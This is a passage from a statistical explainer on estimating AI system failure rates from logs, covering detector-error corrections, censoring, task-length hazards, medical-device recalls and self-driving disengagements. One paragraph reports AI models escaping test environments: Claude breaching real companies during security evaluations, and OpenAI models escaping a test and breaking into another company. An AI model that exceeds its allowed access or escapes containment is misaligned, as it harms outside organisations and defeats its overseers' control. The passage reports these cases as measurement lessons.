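Late reports make the closing date harder to choose. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), sent to Tesla in October 2025, concerns numerous crashes that the company reported several months or more after they happened. It refers to data sources that "were not identifying incidents as intended". According to Claims Journal (2025), companies generally had one or five days from learning of a crash to report it, and Tesla attributed the delays to a problem with its data collection that it had since fixed.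 Before those reports arrived, an analyst would have counted some crashed cars as still running without a failure.

The simplest precaution is to close the log some time before the analysis. If nearly all failures come to light within three months, an analysis on 1 December should stop counting both failures and exposure at 1 September. Three months would not always be enough. The fourth incident at Anthropic took place in January 2026, and the company did not find it until August.

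Babic and colleagues found that 32% of reports on AI devices gave no event date, compared with 22% for medical devices in general. A failure without a date can still be counted when estimating a constant failure rate if it clearly happened while the log was open. To estimate how the hazard changes with age, the analyst needs at least a range of ages for the failure, for instance from the last confirmed good use at age a to the report at age b. The failure then contributes S(a) − S(b), the probability of failing between those ages, to the likelihood.

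The log also needs a rule for periods with no reported failures. Until June 2025, NHTSA required companies to file a report every month even if they had no crashes. The agency dropped this requirement to reduce the burden on companies, according to a notice in the Federal Register. But the monthly reports were statistically useful because they distinguished companies that had looked and found nothing from those that had not looked. An AI operator can get the same information if each copy automatically sends a daily signal to confirm that logging works. If the signal stops in March, the record ends in March, even if the customer's subscription runs until September.

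### Failures that nobody noticed

An undetected failure enters the log as a censored record, indistinguishable from a system that worked. When failures are rare, the constant-rate estimate is roughly proportional to the share of failures detected, so an operator that notices half of its failures will estimate about half the true rate. The confidence interval doesn't account for this error, and as use accumulates it narrows around the wrong rate.

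A log can miss every failure, as Anthropic's tests show. Anthropic had intended the tests to be isolated from the internet. According to Security Affairs' *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*, neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the firm that ran the tests, knew about the open connection until the review began in the week of 23 July. Before then, the log would have shown no break-ins in more than 141,000 runs. Anthropic started looking without any alarm from inside the system, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test and broken into another company (Fortune, 2026).

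NHTSA describes a milder version of the same problem. Some carmakers receive detailed crash data almost immediately, while others may learn of a crash only if the owner contacts them and mentions that the driver-assistance system was on. A carmaker with better access to crash data can therefore report more crashes than a rival with the same safety record. Comparing failure rates between AI companies is similarly risky, because a company that searches harder for failures will tend to record a higher rate.

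Public incident databases cannot fill the gap. They depend on press coverage or voluntary submissions, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out, and developers hold much fuller records of their own systems. When *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) compared two of the main databases in May 2024, one held 905 entries and the other 657, and neither offered any incentive to report. According to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), reliance on the media also overrepresents large, English-speaking companies. *The Agent Incident Registry* adds that successful safeguards are seldom reported and warns against using any of its counts to estimate how often failures occur. The databases can help an operator define failure, because they show what kinds of things go wrong.

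Compulsory reporting is better but far from complete. Ren and colleagues searched two collections of safety reports and found no entry in either for 22 of the 43 AI medical devices in their study that manufacturers had recalled. Some of those recalls may have followed problems that never affected a patient, and the search by product name may have missed some entries, so the figure does not measure under-reporting exactly. But it suggests that the absence of reports is weak evidence that a device works.

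### Correcting for detector errors

Since people cannot read a million transcripts, operators generally use an automated detector, often another language model, to flag possible failures. The detector's sensitivity, Se, is the share of true failures it flags, and its specificity, Sp, is the share of harmless uses it does not flag.

If one million uses included 10 true failures, a detector with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.99% would find 8 of them and raise about 100 false alarms on the other 999,990 uses. The total of 108 flags would be nearly 11 times the true number of failures, and more than nine in ten flags would be false. Even a detector that wrongly flags only one harmless use in 10,000 is therefore far too inaccurate to count such rare failures by itself.

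The standard correction starts from the share of uses that the detector flags, q. If p is the true failure rate, flags come from failures that it catches and harmless uses that it mistakes for failures:

q = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)

Solving for p gives

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this estimator for medical screening tests in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for automated graders. In the example, q is 0.000108, so the top of the fraction is 0.000008 and the bottom is 0.7999. The result is 0.00001, which matches the true rate of 10 failures per million.

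The calculation worked because the example gave the exact specificity. The table keeps the same 108 flags and 80% sensitivity but slightly changes the assumed specificity.

| Assumed specificity | Corrected failures per million |
|---|---|
| 100% | 135 |
| 99.995% | 72.5 |
| 99.991% | 22.5 |
| 99.99% | 10 |
| 99.989% | −2.5 |

An error of a thousandth of a percentage point in the specificity can more than double the estimate or make it negative, because the correction subtracts about 100 expected false alarms from 108 flags and leaves about 8. Even if the specificity is known exactly, the number of flags would vary by chance by about 10 from one million uses to the next. This gives the corrected rate a standard error of about 13 per million when the true rate is 10 per million.

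Measuring specificity that accurately also takes a lot of labelling. To estimate a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 to within about 10%, the operator needs about 100 false alarms, and so a million uses that people have confirmed to be harmless. Real calibration sets are much smaller. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether paired items from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar, and checked it on 164 pairs. The model correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, a specificity of about 97%. That may be adequate when similar pairs are common, but a failure detector with the same specificity would raise about 32,000 false alarms in a million harmless uses.

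For rare failures, it is usually better to have people read every flag. Reading 108 transcripts takes a day or two and removes the false alarms, leaving 8 confirmed failures. Dividing by the sensitivity of 80% gives an estimate of 10 failures in total. The operator then needs to know only the sensitivity, which is much easier to measure than the specificity. If the grader catches 61 of 70 known failures, for example, a 95% interval for sensitivity runs from about 77% to 93%, which puts the true count between about 8.6 and 10.4. This range does not include chance variation in the failures themselves. The same approach would suit OpenAI's figures. A rate of 3.7 flags per 100,000 replies means that the grader's specificity on that traffic is at least about 99.996%, but it does not show how many of the flags are right. A sample of 700,000 replies, roughly the number used for GPT-5.4, would produce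 about 26 flags to read.

The 80% sensitivity may be optimistic. Zhang and colleagues compared the automatic pass/fail check on their ordering agent with a full human review of the same simulated conversations. In one batch, the check caught 2 of 9 recurring problems (22%, 95% interval 6% to 55%). If a detector with that sensitivity had found the 8 confirmed failures, the true number would be about 36, with a plausible range of 15 to 127. In a batch of 100 conversations, the check flagged nothing, although the reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. The correction cannot help there, because it returns zero or a negative number when q is zero.

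The language model behind the check could detect some of these problems, and it wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. But its scoring form had categories only for intent, brand voice and personalisation, and the pass/fail check did not use the scores anyway. The check failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. An operator should therefore measure the sensitivity of the whole process that turns a bad answer into a log entry, not just the sensitivity of the model. These figures come from one product, and the test conversations deliberately included many of the multi-step situations that the check handled worst, so other detectors may well do better.

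Human review also misses failures. When two people independently labelled 80 conversations from the same agent, one flagged 15 and the other 9, with 8 in common. Most of the disagreements were real defects that one of them had overlooked. A detector's sensitivity measured against a single reviewer is therefore likely to be too high, because the comparison leaves out failures that both the reviewer and the detector missed.

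A grader may need to be recalibrated when the model changes. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured graders by J = Se + Sp − 1, the denominator of the correction formula. The variance of the corrected rate grows as 1/J². One grader had a J of 0.53 on biology answers from one model and 0.18 on answers from another. In one comparison, using the same calibration for two models led to a confident conclusion that the worse model was better. An operator who measures sensitivity once and keeps using that value after an update could mistake a change in the detector's sensitivity for a change in the system's failure rate.

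Detector errors can also distort the relation between load and failure, which is the main thing the traffic method estimates. In a pass/fail regression, the probability of a flag at load x is Se × F(x) + (1 − Sp) × (1 − F(x)), where F(x) is the probability of a true failure, Se is the detector's sensitivity and Sp is its specificity. At light loads, nearly all the flags may be false alarms, which makes the fitted curve too flat, as queues from further down the road could have done at the Czech merge. Analysts can use the flag probability in the likelihood in place of F(x), but they still need an accurate value for the specificity. It is simpler to fit the curve to failures that people have confirmed.

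### Systems that leave because they are risky

The remaining problem is informative censoring, where records end for reasons connected with the risk of failure. Suppose 500 of a company's 1,000 systems do risky work and fail at a rate of 9 per 1,000 system-months, while the other 500 fail at 1 per 1,000. Customers grow uneasy about the risky systems and withdraw them after one month, but keep the others for a year.

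| Systems | Months followed | System-months | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 risky | 1 | 500 | 4.5 |
| 500 safe | 12 | 6,000 | 6 |
| All 1,000 | | 6,500 | 10.5 |

Dividing total failures by total exposure gives 10.5/6,500, or about 1.6 per 1,000 system-months. The average rate across the 1,000 systems is 5 per 1,000, about three times as high. (The table ignores the small loss of exposure when a system fails.) The counts are correct, but the first rate is lower because the safe systems stayed in the log longer as a result of being safe, and so supply 92% of the exposure.

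The figure of 1.6 correctly describes how often failures occurred per month of actual use, and it may predict next year's failures quite well if customers keep withdrawing risky systems in the same way. But it is badly wrong as an estimate for a new customer who asks how often a typical system fails, or as a forecast of failures if contracts prevented early withdrawal.

No system's hazard changes with age, but the same log makes it look as if it does. In the first month, the 1,000 systems have about 5 failures in 1,000 system-months. Over the next eleven months, the 500 that remain have about 5.5 failures in 5,500 system-months, or 1 per 1,000. The hazard therefore seems to drop by four-fifths after the first month, and a Weibull fit would tend to give a shape below 1, as if the systems had matured. Only the first month gives the right average, because no system had left yet.

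The failures that would have followed a withdrawal are missing, so no test on exit dates alone can rule out this kind of bias. The operator should therefore log why each record ended, by category, such as contract expiry, cost, loss of contact, or worry about the system's answers. It should also log features that might explain both the risk and the withdrawal, such as the type of work. The condition that Monod and colleagues state may then hold within each type of work. If the log shows which systems did risky work, the analyst can estimate 9 and 1 separately and average them, weighted by the number of systems, to get 5.

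The company can sometimes keep following a system after it leaves the log, because a customer who turns off monitoring or changes contracts may still be using the system and willing to report serious failures. If the customer has stopped using it, there is no further use to record.

Weighting can help if some risky systems remain. Suppose that 50 of the 500 stay for the full year and that, among the risky systems, staying is unrelated to the chance of failure. Each risky system has a one-in-ten probability of staying, so each one that stays gets a weight of 10 from the second month, to represent itself and nine that left. Over those eleven months, the 50 systems are expected to have 4.95 failures, which count as 49.5. Adding the 4.5 from the first month and the 6 from the safe systems gives a weighted total of 60 failures in 12,000 system-months, or 5 per 1,000. Without weights, the estimate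 would be about 2.2. The weighted estimate is noisier, because about five observed failures supply more than four-fifths of the total, and one more or one fewer of them would shift the rate by about 0.8 per 1,000. In the original example, no risky system stays beyond the first month, so none can be weighted to represent those that left.

When the reasons for leaving are unknown, the operator should report a range. Assuming that every withdrawn system would have failed the moment it left is the most extreme option, and it gives about 78 failures per 1,000 system-months, which is too pessimistic to be useful. The operator can get a more informative range by assuming that the withdrawn systems would have kept failing at some multiple of the rate among those that stayed. The missing exposure is 500 systems for eleven months, or 5,500 system-months. At the same rate as the others, the withdrawn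 systems would have added 5.5 failures, making the overall rate 1.3 per 1,000, and at ten times that rate they would have added 55, making it 5.5. This range is wide, but it includes the true average of 5, whereas a conventional 95% confidence interval around the pooled estimate of 1.6 would have an upper limit of about 3.

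## Choosing a likelihood that matches the log

An analyst builds a likelihood from the probability of each record, so the right formula depends on what the records contain, even if the underlying failures are the same. A traffic log shows whether traffic broke down after a known flow. A company that follows each copy of an AI system has the age at which the copy first failed, and the operator of a self-driving fleet has a count of failures and the number of miles driven.

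### Three kinds of log

| Kind of log | Contents of one record | Contribution to the likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail per use | Load x; d = 1 for a failure, 0 otherwise | F(x)^d × (1 − F(x))^(1−d) |
| Time to first failure | Age t at the end of the record; d = 1 if it ended in a failure, 0 otherwise | f(t)^d × S(t)^(1−d) |
| Repeated failures | Exposure T; number of failures n | e^(−rT) × (rT)^n / n! |

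In a pass/fail log, F(x) is the probability that a single use fails at load x. The formula is Mikolasek's corrected traffic likelihood, with x in place of vehicle flow.

In a first-failure log, S(t) is the probability of surviving to age t and f(t) is the density of failure at that age. The density and the Kaplan-Meier estimator are both valid because the log records the exact age at failure.

The choice between these two formulas depends partly on how the company detects failures. Suppose it keeps no continuous log but audits each copy once, to check whether it has ever given a dangerous answer. A copy that fails its audit at seven months first gave such an answer at some unknown earlier age, so it contributes F(7), the probability of failing by seven months, rather than the density f(7). Age here corresponds to traffic flow, and an analyst who used the density or Kaplan-Meier would repeat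 the traffic engineers' mistake by treating the age at audit as the exact age at failure.

A first-failure log for an agent, an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, can measure time in steps. Let h₁ be the probability of failing at step 1, h₂ the probability of failing at step 2 after passing step 1, and so on. These probabilities are called hazards. A run that fails at step 3 contributes (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × h₃ to the likelihood. Because each step is a pass/fail record, ordinary logistic regression can estimate the hazards. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses this form, with censoring at step 20, though its event is a claim that ends a test episode, not a failure in service.

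A repeated-failure log suits systems that go back into service after failing. Its likelihood is the Poisson probability of n failures, assuming they arrive independently at a constant rate r. If the company in the invented log had restarted its eight failed copies, they might have run for another two system-years in total before recording stopped. At 2 failures per 100 system-years, the expected number of further failures would be 0.04. Two further failures would therefore be strong evidence that these copies, or the customers using them, were riskier than the rest, but a log that stops at each copy's first failure would not record them.

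### When the three formulas agree

If load makes no difference, every use has the same probability of failure, p. With d failures in n uses, the pass/fail likelihood is

p^d × (1 − p)^(n−d)

and its maximum is at p = d/n. For small p, 1 − p is very close to e^(−p), so the likelihood is close to p^d × e^(−pn). At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, this approximation changes the probability of each uneventful use by about one part in two million.

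A first-failure log with a constant hazard has the likelihood r^d × e^(−rT), as derived for the invented log. Multiplying the Poisson probabilities of all systems gives the same expression times factors that do not contain r, where d is the total number of failures and T is the total exposure. All three logs therefore give the same estimate of r, failures divided by exposure, whether exposure is measured in uses, system-years or miles.

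This agreement also limits the damage from choosing the wrong formula. If the traffic engineers had fixed the Weibull shape k at 1, the extra factor of k in their likelihood would have had no effect, and both formulas would have given nearly the same scale. The mistake matters when an analyst also estimates k, which determines how steeply the risk rises. An operator who needs only one average rate can keep whichever log is most convenient.

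### Looking for an AI equivalent of traffic flow

To estimate more than an average from a pass/fail log, the operator needs a load. The load should vary widely between uses, be measurable before the outcome, and be recorded for successes as well as failures. Traffic flow meets these conditions, because a detector counts vehicles whether or not a queue follows.

Task length is the best-studied candidate for AI. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures a task's length by how long a person needs to do it and fits a curve of success against length. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) explains METR's results by a constant risk of failure per minute of human time. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would then complete a quarter of two-hour tasks.

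Ord withdrew this explanation in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A Weibull fit to METR's data had given shapes below 1 for every model, mostly about 0.6. METR's own curve, the log-logistic, fits slightly better than the Weibull, but the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time is 20 times shorter on the Weibull curve. An operator concerned with failures in 1 use in 10,000 would depend on a part of the curve even further from most of the data.

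METR's data form a pass/fail log, in which each run has a known load (the task's length) and an outcome. A two-hour task is a separate task, not a continuation of a one-hour task. A shape of 0.6 therefore describes how failure increases from shorter tasks to longer ones, just as the shape of 6.75 at the Czech merge describes how breakdowns increase with flow. Ord instead interprets it as a hazard that falls while the agent works through a single task.

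*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that the data cannot support that interpretation. If every task has a constant hazard but some tasks are harder than others, the successes at long lengths come mostly from the easier tasks, so the overall success rate falls more slowly than it would for a typical task. Zhao simulated such a mixture and obtained a fitted shape of 0.53, although no simulated task had a falling hazard.

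Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the two explanations. If a task has a constant hazard λ, one run of length t succeeds with probability e^(−λt), and two independent runs both succeed with probability e^(−2λt), which is also the chance of succeeding once at a task twice as long and equally hard per minute. If the hazard rises within a task, two successes correspond to one success at a task less than twice as long. Zhao applied this comparison to METR's runs and found no clear sign of a falling hazard in any model. For nine of the ten strongest models in the newer data release, the results pointed to a rising hazard. But when Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed with people, none of the ten results was clear.

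Even comparing repeated runs assumes that the early part of a long task is as easy as the same work in a short task. Zhao tested this with chains of arithmetic in which a 24-step task was the first half of a 48-step one. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got the 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in only 573 of 800 when another 24 followed. If the risk per step were constant at the rate estimated from the short task, 76% of runs would get all 48 steps right, but only 72% got even the first 24 right.

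In a follow-up experiment, most of the extra errors came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, had a larger drop of 31.5 percentage points when the task grew from 48 to 96 steps, and the longer lists accounted for about half of it. These tasks were artificial, but they show that it is risky to measure a failure rate per step on short tasks and extrapolate it to long ones. It seems safer to treat length as affecting the whole task and estimate the risk at each length.

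Human time is hard to obtain for deployed systems, because nobody times a person on each customer's request. Input length is much easier to measure, and Zhao's experiments give some reason to expect it to affect risk. An operator could also have each request rated for difficulty before the system starts work. The number of steps the agent takes is a poor load because it depends on the outcome. An agent that deletes the wrong folder at step 3 may stop there, while one that is struggling may continue for hundreds of steps. Steps taken work better as the exposure in a first-failure log.

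These experiments concern failures to complete a task, which are common in tests. Serious harm may depend on other factors. The danger in an answer about medicine doses probably depends more on the drug than on the length of the question, and an agent's ability to delete files depends on its permissions. There may be no single quantity that works for AI as flow does for traffic.

Without a load, the operator still has an average failure rate, but it applies only to the current mix of uses. Suppose short tasks fail seriously once in 10,000 uses and long tasks 20 times in 10,000. If long tasks make up 10% of use, the overall rate is 2.9 per 10,000. If customers come to trust the system and long tasks grow to 30% of use, the rate rises to 6.7 per 10,000, although neither kind of task has become riskier.

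A traffic engineer can use the fitted curve to predict the effect of such a shift, and can use breakdowns at moderate flows to help estimate the risk at heavy flows. An AI operator with no comparable measure of load can divide uses into categories, such as medical questions or tasks with permission to delete files. But estimating a separate failure rate for each category uses only the failures in that category, and there may be none.

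### Recalls of AI medical devices

Public records of AI medical devices form a first-failure log, giving the date each device was authorised and the date of any recall. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, compared 950 devices cleared by the FDA with the agency's recall database in November 2024 and found that manufacturers had recalled 60 of them (6.3%). The Kaplan-Meier estimate of the share free of recall was 96.6% at one year, 93.5% at three years and 91.8% at five. The censoring-adjusted risk of a recall within five years is therefore 8.2%, about 30% higher than the raw share.

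The raw share is lower because many of the devices are new. The number of authorised AI devices has grown exponentially (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025, *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*), so a large part of the list has had little time to accumulate recalls. Kaplan-Meier allows for this, but only devices cleared before late 2020 had entered their fifth year by the time of the study. The 8.2% estimate therefore depends on newer devices being recalled at that age at the same rate as the older ones, which is uncertain because the technology changes so quickly.

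A Weibull curve can summarise how the risk changes with age. Since S(t) = e^(−(t/a)^k), the quantity −ln S(t) equals (t/a)^k. It is 0.0346 at one year and 0.0856 at five. The scale a cancels when one is divided by the other:

5^k = 0.0856 / 0.0346 = 2.47

k = ln 2.47 / ln 5 = 0.56

A shape of 0.56 means the hazard falls steeply with age. The same figures give about 3.5 recalls per 100 device-years in the first year, 1.6 in the second and third, and 0.9 in the fourth and fifth. An analyst who assumed that the first-year rate continued would predict recalls of 15.9% of devices by five years, almost twice the Kaplan-Meier figure.

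| Years since clearance | Kaplan-Meier | Weibull, shape 0.56 | Constant first-year rate | Two groups with constant rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4% | 3.4% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 6.2% | 9.9% | 6.9% |
| 5 | 8.2% | 8.2% | 15.9% | 8.2% |
| 10 | no estimate | 11.9% | 29.2% | 9.0% |

The Weibull curve passes through the one-year and five-year points by construction, so only the three-year figure tests it. The curve comes within 0.3 percentage points of that figure, which is encouraging, but the model in the last column also fits. It assumes that about 9% of devices have a constant recall rate of 0.47 a year and that manufacturers never recall the others. No device becomes safer with age in this model. The overall hazard falls because recalls gradually remove the recall-prone devices from the group, just as easy tasks came to dominate the successes in Zhao's mixture.

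Lee and colleagues' suggestion that FDA clearance may overlook early failures remains plausible under both models. If a device has gone five years without a recall, the Weibull model implies that its own hazard has fallen, while the two-group model implies that it was probably in the safer group from the start. The two models also give different estimates when extrapolated to ten years.

To look for risk factors, Lee and colleagues instead fitted a logistic regression to whether each device had ever been recalled. The odds of recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation and 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies. The regression adjusted for clearance date only by separating 2020–2024 from earlier years. A device cleared in January 2020 had almost five years in which to be recalled, while one cleared in early 2024 had less than one. If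 devices without reported validation were older on average within these groups, part of their higher odds would come from longer exposure.

Because the log includes recall dates, a model of the time to recall can use the full record. If the log had only yes-or-no outcomes, a better regression would use the complementary log-log link from the traffic example and include the logarithm of time on the market as a term.

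### Risk factors for a recall

Ren and colleagues fitted such a model to 903 devices from Windecker and colleagues' data set. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of these devices by 31 August 2024. Lee and colleagues counted 17 more recalled devices, but they had only 47 more devices and about three more months of records, which is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The two teams probably identified recalls differently.

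In Ren and colleagues' model, the hazard is a Weibull curve multiplied by a hazard ratio for each feature of the device. A hazard ratio of 2 means twice the recall rate at every age. With more than 30 features and only 43 recalls, ordinary maximum likelihood would probably produce large effect estimates from chance patterns.

The researchers therefore used a Bayesian model, which combines the likelihood with a prior distribution for the unknown parameters. Their prior, called a regularised horseshoe, pulls most effects towards zero but allows a few to remain large. They set it by guessing that about five features mattered, and performance changed little when they guessed 10 or 15 instead. This shrinkage reduces false alarms, but it can't replace the information that more recalls would have provided.

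Products that combine software with hardware had the largest hazard ratio, 4.45 (95% interval 1.92 to 10.66). Manufacturers had recalled 29 of 239 such products (12.1%) and 14 of 664 software-only products (2.1%), so the difference is visible before any modelling. It is less clear how much of the difference is due to the AI, because a scanner can be recalled for a faulty cable or motor even if its AI works perfectly.

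The main hypothesis, about clinical evidence, had weaker support. Devices missing information about clinical studies had a hazard ratio of 1.39, but the interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52. Ren and colleagues counted a feature as a risk if its hazard ratio had at least an 80% probability of exceeding 1, which is a fairly lenient standard.

The model also estimates recall risk for particular combinations of features. For example, it estimates a 48.8% risk of recall within one year, with an interval from 9.8% to 98.3%, for a North American radiology product with software and hardware, no clinical performance study, and a usage problem reported in European safety notices but not in the FDA's database. The interval is too wide to distinguish a fairly reliable product from one that is almost certain to be recalled. Only 25 of the 903 devices appeared in the European notices alone, and even fewer can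 have matched the whole profile.

For the same kind of product with no reported problems, the risk is 0.42% at 30 days and 4.9% at one year. This is almost proportional to time, which implies a shape close to 1. The hazard within a profile therefore seems nearly constant, whereas it falls steeply across Lee and colleagues' whole sample. This fits the explanation that much of the fall comes from mixing products with different risks, although a problem with the timing of the reports makes the comparison less reliable.

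### Reports made after authorisation

Ren and colleagues started each device's record at authorisation, but for each type of problem they gave the device a fixed yes or no, depending on whether anyone had reported that problem by the closing date. The model therefore treats a report from a device's fourth year as known on its first day. A device recalled after six months had only those six months to accumulate reports before its recall.

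Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias. Yang, Burgess and Schooling (2025) explain it in *Illustrating the structures of bias from immortal time using directed acyclic graphs* by asking whether winning a Nobel Prize prolongs life. Scientists have to live long enough to win, so a comparison that counts laureates as winners from the date of their discovery gives them years in which they could not have died.

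To see the size of the error, suppose 1,000 devices all have a recall rate of 2 per 100 device-years. After one year, half of those still on the market receive a problem report by chance. Over two years, there are about 30 recalls of devices without a report and 10 of devices with one.

| How the analyst counts exposure | Recalls per 100 device-years, with a report | Recalls per 100 device-years, without a report |
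|---|---|---|
| Reports known from the start | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Reports counted from their date | 2.0 | 2.0 |

With the first method, reports seem to reduce the risk of a recall by two-thirds, although they are unrelated to it. The second method counts every device's first year in the no-report group, and the difference disappears. Yang and colleagues note that correct counting may still leave a bias in real data, because devices that last long enough to receive a report can differ from the others.

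The reports in Ren and colleagues' study could also bias the result in the opposite direction. Their methods don't describe a cut-off at the recall date, so a report made during or after a recall could count as a risk factor for it. A European safety notice is a manufacturer's announcement of a corrective action, and may concern the same fault as the recall. In the invented example, if manufacturers issued a notice with each recall, every recalled device would have a report and the hazard ratio would be infinite.

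In the actual data, manufacturers had recalled 8 of the 16 devices with reports in both the European and FDA sources, compared with 22 of the 826 with reports in neither. Either the reports gave warning of recalls or the recalls prompted many of the reports, and the published totals can't show which. Either way, the 48.8% risk is unsuitable as a forecast at authorisation, because nobody knows then that a usage problem will appear. It would be more useful to estimate how much the risk rises after a report, using a model in which each report takes effect on its own date.

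Whether a product contains hardware is known from the start, so this problem does not directly affect the ratio of 4.45, although adjusting for the wrongly timed reports could still have shifted it. The estimated shape is also in doubt, because immortal time removes early recalls from the group with reports and makes that group's hazard appear to rise with age.

### From recalls to failures per mile

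Even a perfect model of these data would not give the failure rate of medical AI in use. A recall is a regulatory event that applies to a product. The log counts a recalled product once, at its first recall, however many patients it has harmed, however many units the recall covers, and even if it is recalled again. Time is also measured by the calendar, regardless of how heavily hospitals use each product.

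Some faults never lead to a recall. Lee and colleagues could not include software updates that manufacturers did not label as recalls, so a company can fix its AI without a recall appearing in the data. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices and accounted for 92% of the recall events. As with the adverse-event reports, however, we cannot tell whether their products are worse without data on use.

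Self-driving car tests in California provide a log with a better measure of exposure. Companies there reported each disengagement, in which the car leaves autonomous mode, together with the miles driven. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, analysed 479 disengagements from December 2017 to November 2019. Since a car returns to service afterwards, they used the repeated-failure likelihood, with the expected number of disengagements in month t equal to

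miles driven × e^(α + βt)

Each company has its own α and β. A negative β means that disengagements per mile are falling.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Change per month | Variance relative to Poisson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% | 2.03 |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% | 1.09 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% | 2.99 |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% | 1.12 |

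Waymo had the most disengagements and the lowest rate, because its cars drove much further. Zoox had about a quarter as many disengagements but seven times the rate. A safety ranking based on disengagement counts alone would have put Waymo last.

The final column checks the Poisson assumption. Poisson counts have a variance equal to their mean, but the variance of Waymo's monthly counts around the fitted line was about twice the mean, and Pony AI's was about three times. This can happen when disengagements come in clusters or when the routes change from month to month. To allow for this, Pan and colleagues multiplied each standard error by the square root of the figure in that column. Waymo's trend then has an approximate 95% interval from −5% to +1% per month, so it is unclear whether its cars were improving. Cruise and Pony AI still show clear improvements.

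*Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021), by Jie Min and colleagues, had earlier modelled the disengagements of individual vehicles. That approach can separate a general improvement from differences between cars, which are hidden in monthly totals for a whole company. Neither analysis measures harm, because most disengagements do not lead to a crash and a car can behave dangerously without a disengagement. The data are also seven years old, so we can learn little from them about the cars now on the road.

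The same model could apply to AI agents, with hours of work or software tool calls in place of miles. Pan and colleagues report that no public repository yet records agents' failures together with their exposure and operating conditions. A company that runs its own agents can collect such data more easily, since its servers can count every tool call, including those without a failure.

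## How many failures are needed

Mikolasek advises traffic engineers to record at least 50 breakdowns before they estimate a capacity distribution, and 100 to 200 for temporary measurements, such as those at roadworks. These thresholds come from a 2026 simulation that tested the corrected likelihood. Whether they suit AI depends on how much of the estimation error is specific to traffic and how much would appear in any log with the same number of failures.

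### The simulation behind the thresholds

Mikolasek kept the flows from the Czech work zone, chose a Weibull distribution for capacity, and used random draws to decide where breakdowns occurred. Mikolasek then fitted the corrected likelihood to each artificial dataset and compared the estimated curve with the chosen Weibull curve.

The simulation used eight dataset sizes, with 13 to 260 expected breakdowns, and three capacity distributions, which made breakdowns more or less rare. Fifteen random runs of each combination gave 360 datasets. Mikolasek then fitted a line relating the average relative error of the estimated curve to the number of breakdowns, d:

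error = 0.4456 − 0.0735 × ln d

The line gives an error of about 16% at 50 breakdowns, 11% at 100 and 6% at 200. Each doubling removes about five percentage points, so the line reaches zero near 430 breakdowns and then gives negative errors, which are impossible. It summarises the range that Mikolasek tested and should not be extrapolated.

The line also gives only the average error. Its R-squared is 0.44, so the number of breakdowns explains less than half of the variation in error between runs, and most of the rest is luck. The estimate from a single run with about 100 breakdowns could be off by 30%, and an operator with one real log cannot tell whether its estimate is accurate.

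Mikolasek's summary describes improvements beyond the recommended range as marginal, with an expected error below 5%. By the fitted line, the error falls to 5% only at about 218 breakdowns, and the expected error at 100 is roughly 10%.

In 2020, Mikolasek had reached the same thresholds with the least-squares method and 255 artificial datasets, so the thresholds do not seem to depend much on the fitting method. However, both simulations started from the same roadworks, so the thresholds may not apply elsewhere. Mikolasek's regression gives errors of about 14%, 9% and 5% at 50, 100 and 200 breakdowns. In 15 runs with about 51 expected breakdowns, the average error was 12% and the worst was 35%.

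### What theory predicts

For a constant failure rate, theory gives the precision directly. The curvature of the log-likelihood at its peak is −d/r², which makes the standard error of the estimated rate r/√d. Dividing by the rate gives the relative standard error:

1/√d

The relative standard error is about 14% for 50 failures, 10% for 100 and 7% for 200. The formula has no threshold. Going from 49 failures to 50 lowers the relative standard error from 14.3% to 14.1%, so a log with 45 failures is nearly as good as one that just meets Mikolasek's minimum of 50.

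Health statisticians use the same formula for death rates but have set a different threshold. The US National Center for Health Statistics used to withhold rates based on fewer than 20 events, which corresponds to a relative standard error of about 23% (Parker, Talih and colleagues, 2023, *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Rates and Counts*). Kochanek, Murphy and colleagues, in *Implementation of New Data Presentation Standards for Rates and Counts for Mortality*, call this limit "a convenient, if somewhat arbitrary, benchmark". The agency has since switched to rules that combine a minimum sample size with the relative width of the confidence interval.

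Estimating how risk changes with load takes more information than estimating one rate. Wang (2020), in *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events*, derived the precision of a logistic regression when events are very rare. In that situation, logistic regression and the complementary log-log regression from the traffic example are almost the same. With the logarithm of load as the only input, Wang's result implies that the squared relative standard error of the estimated failure probability is about

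(1 + z²)/d

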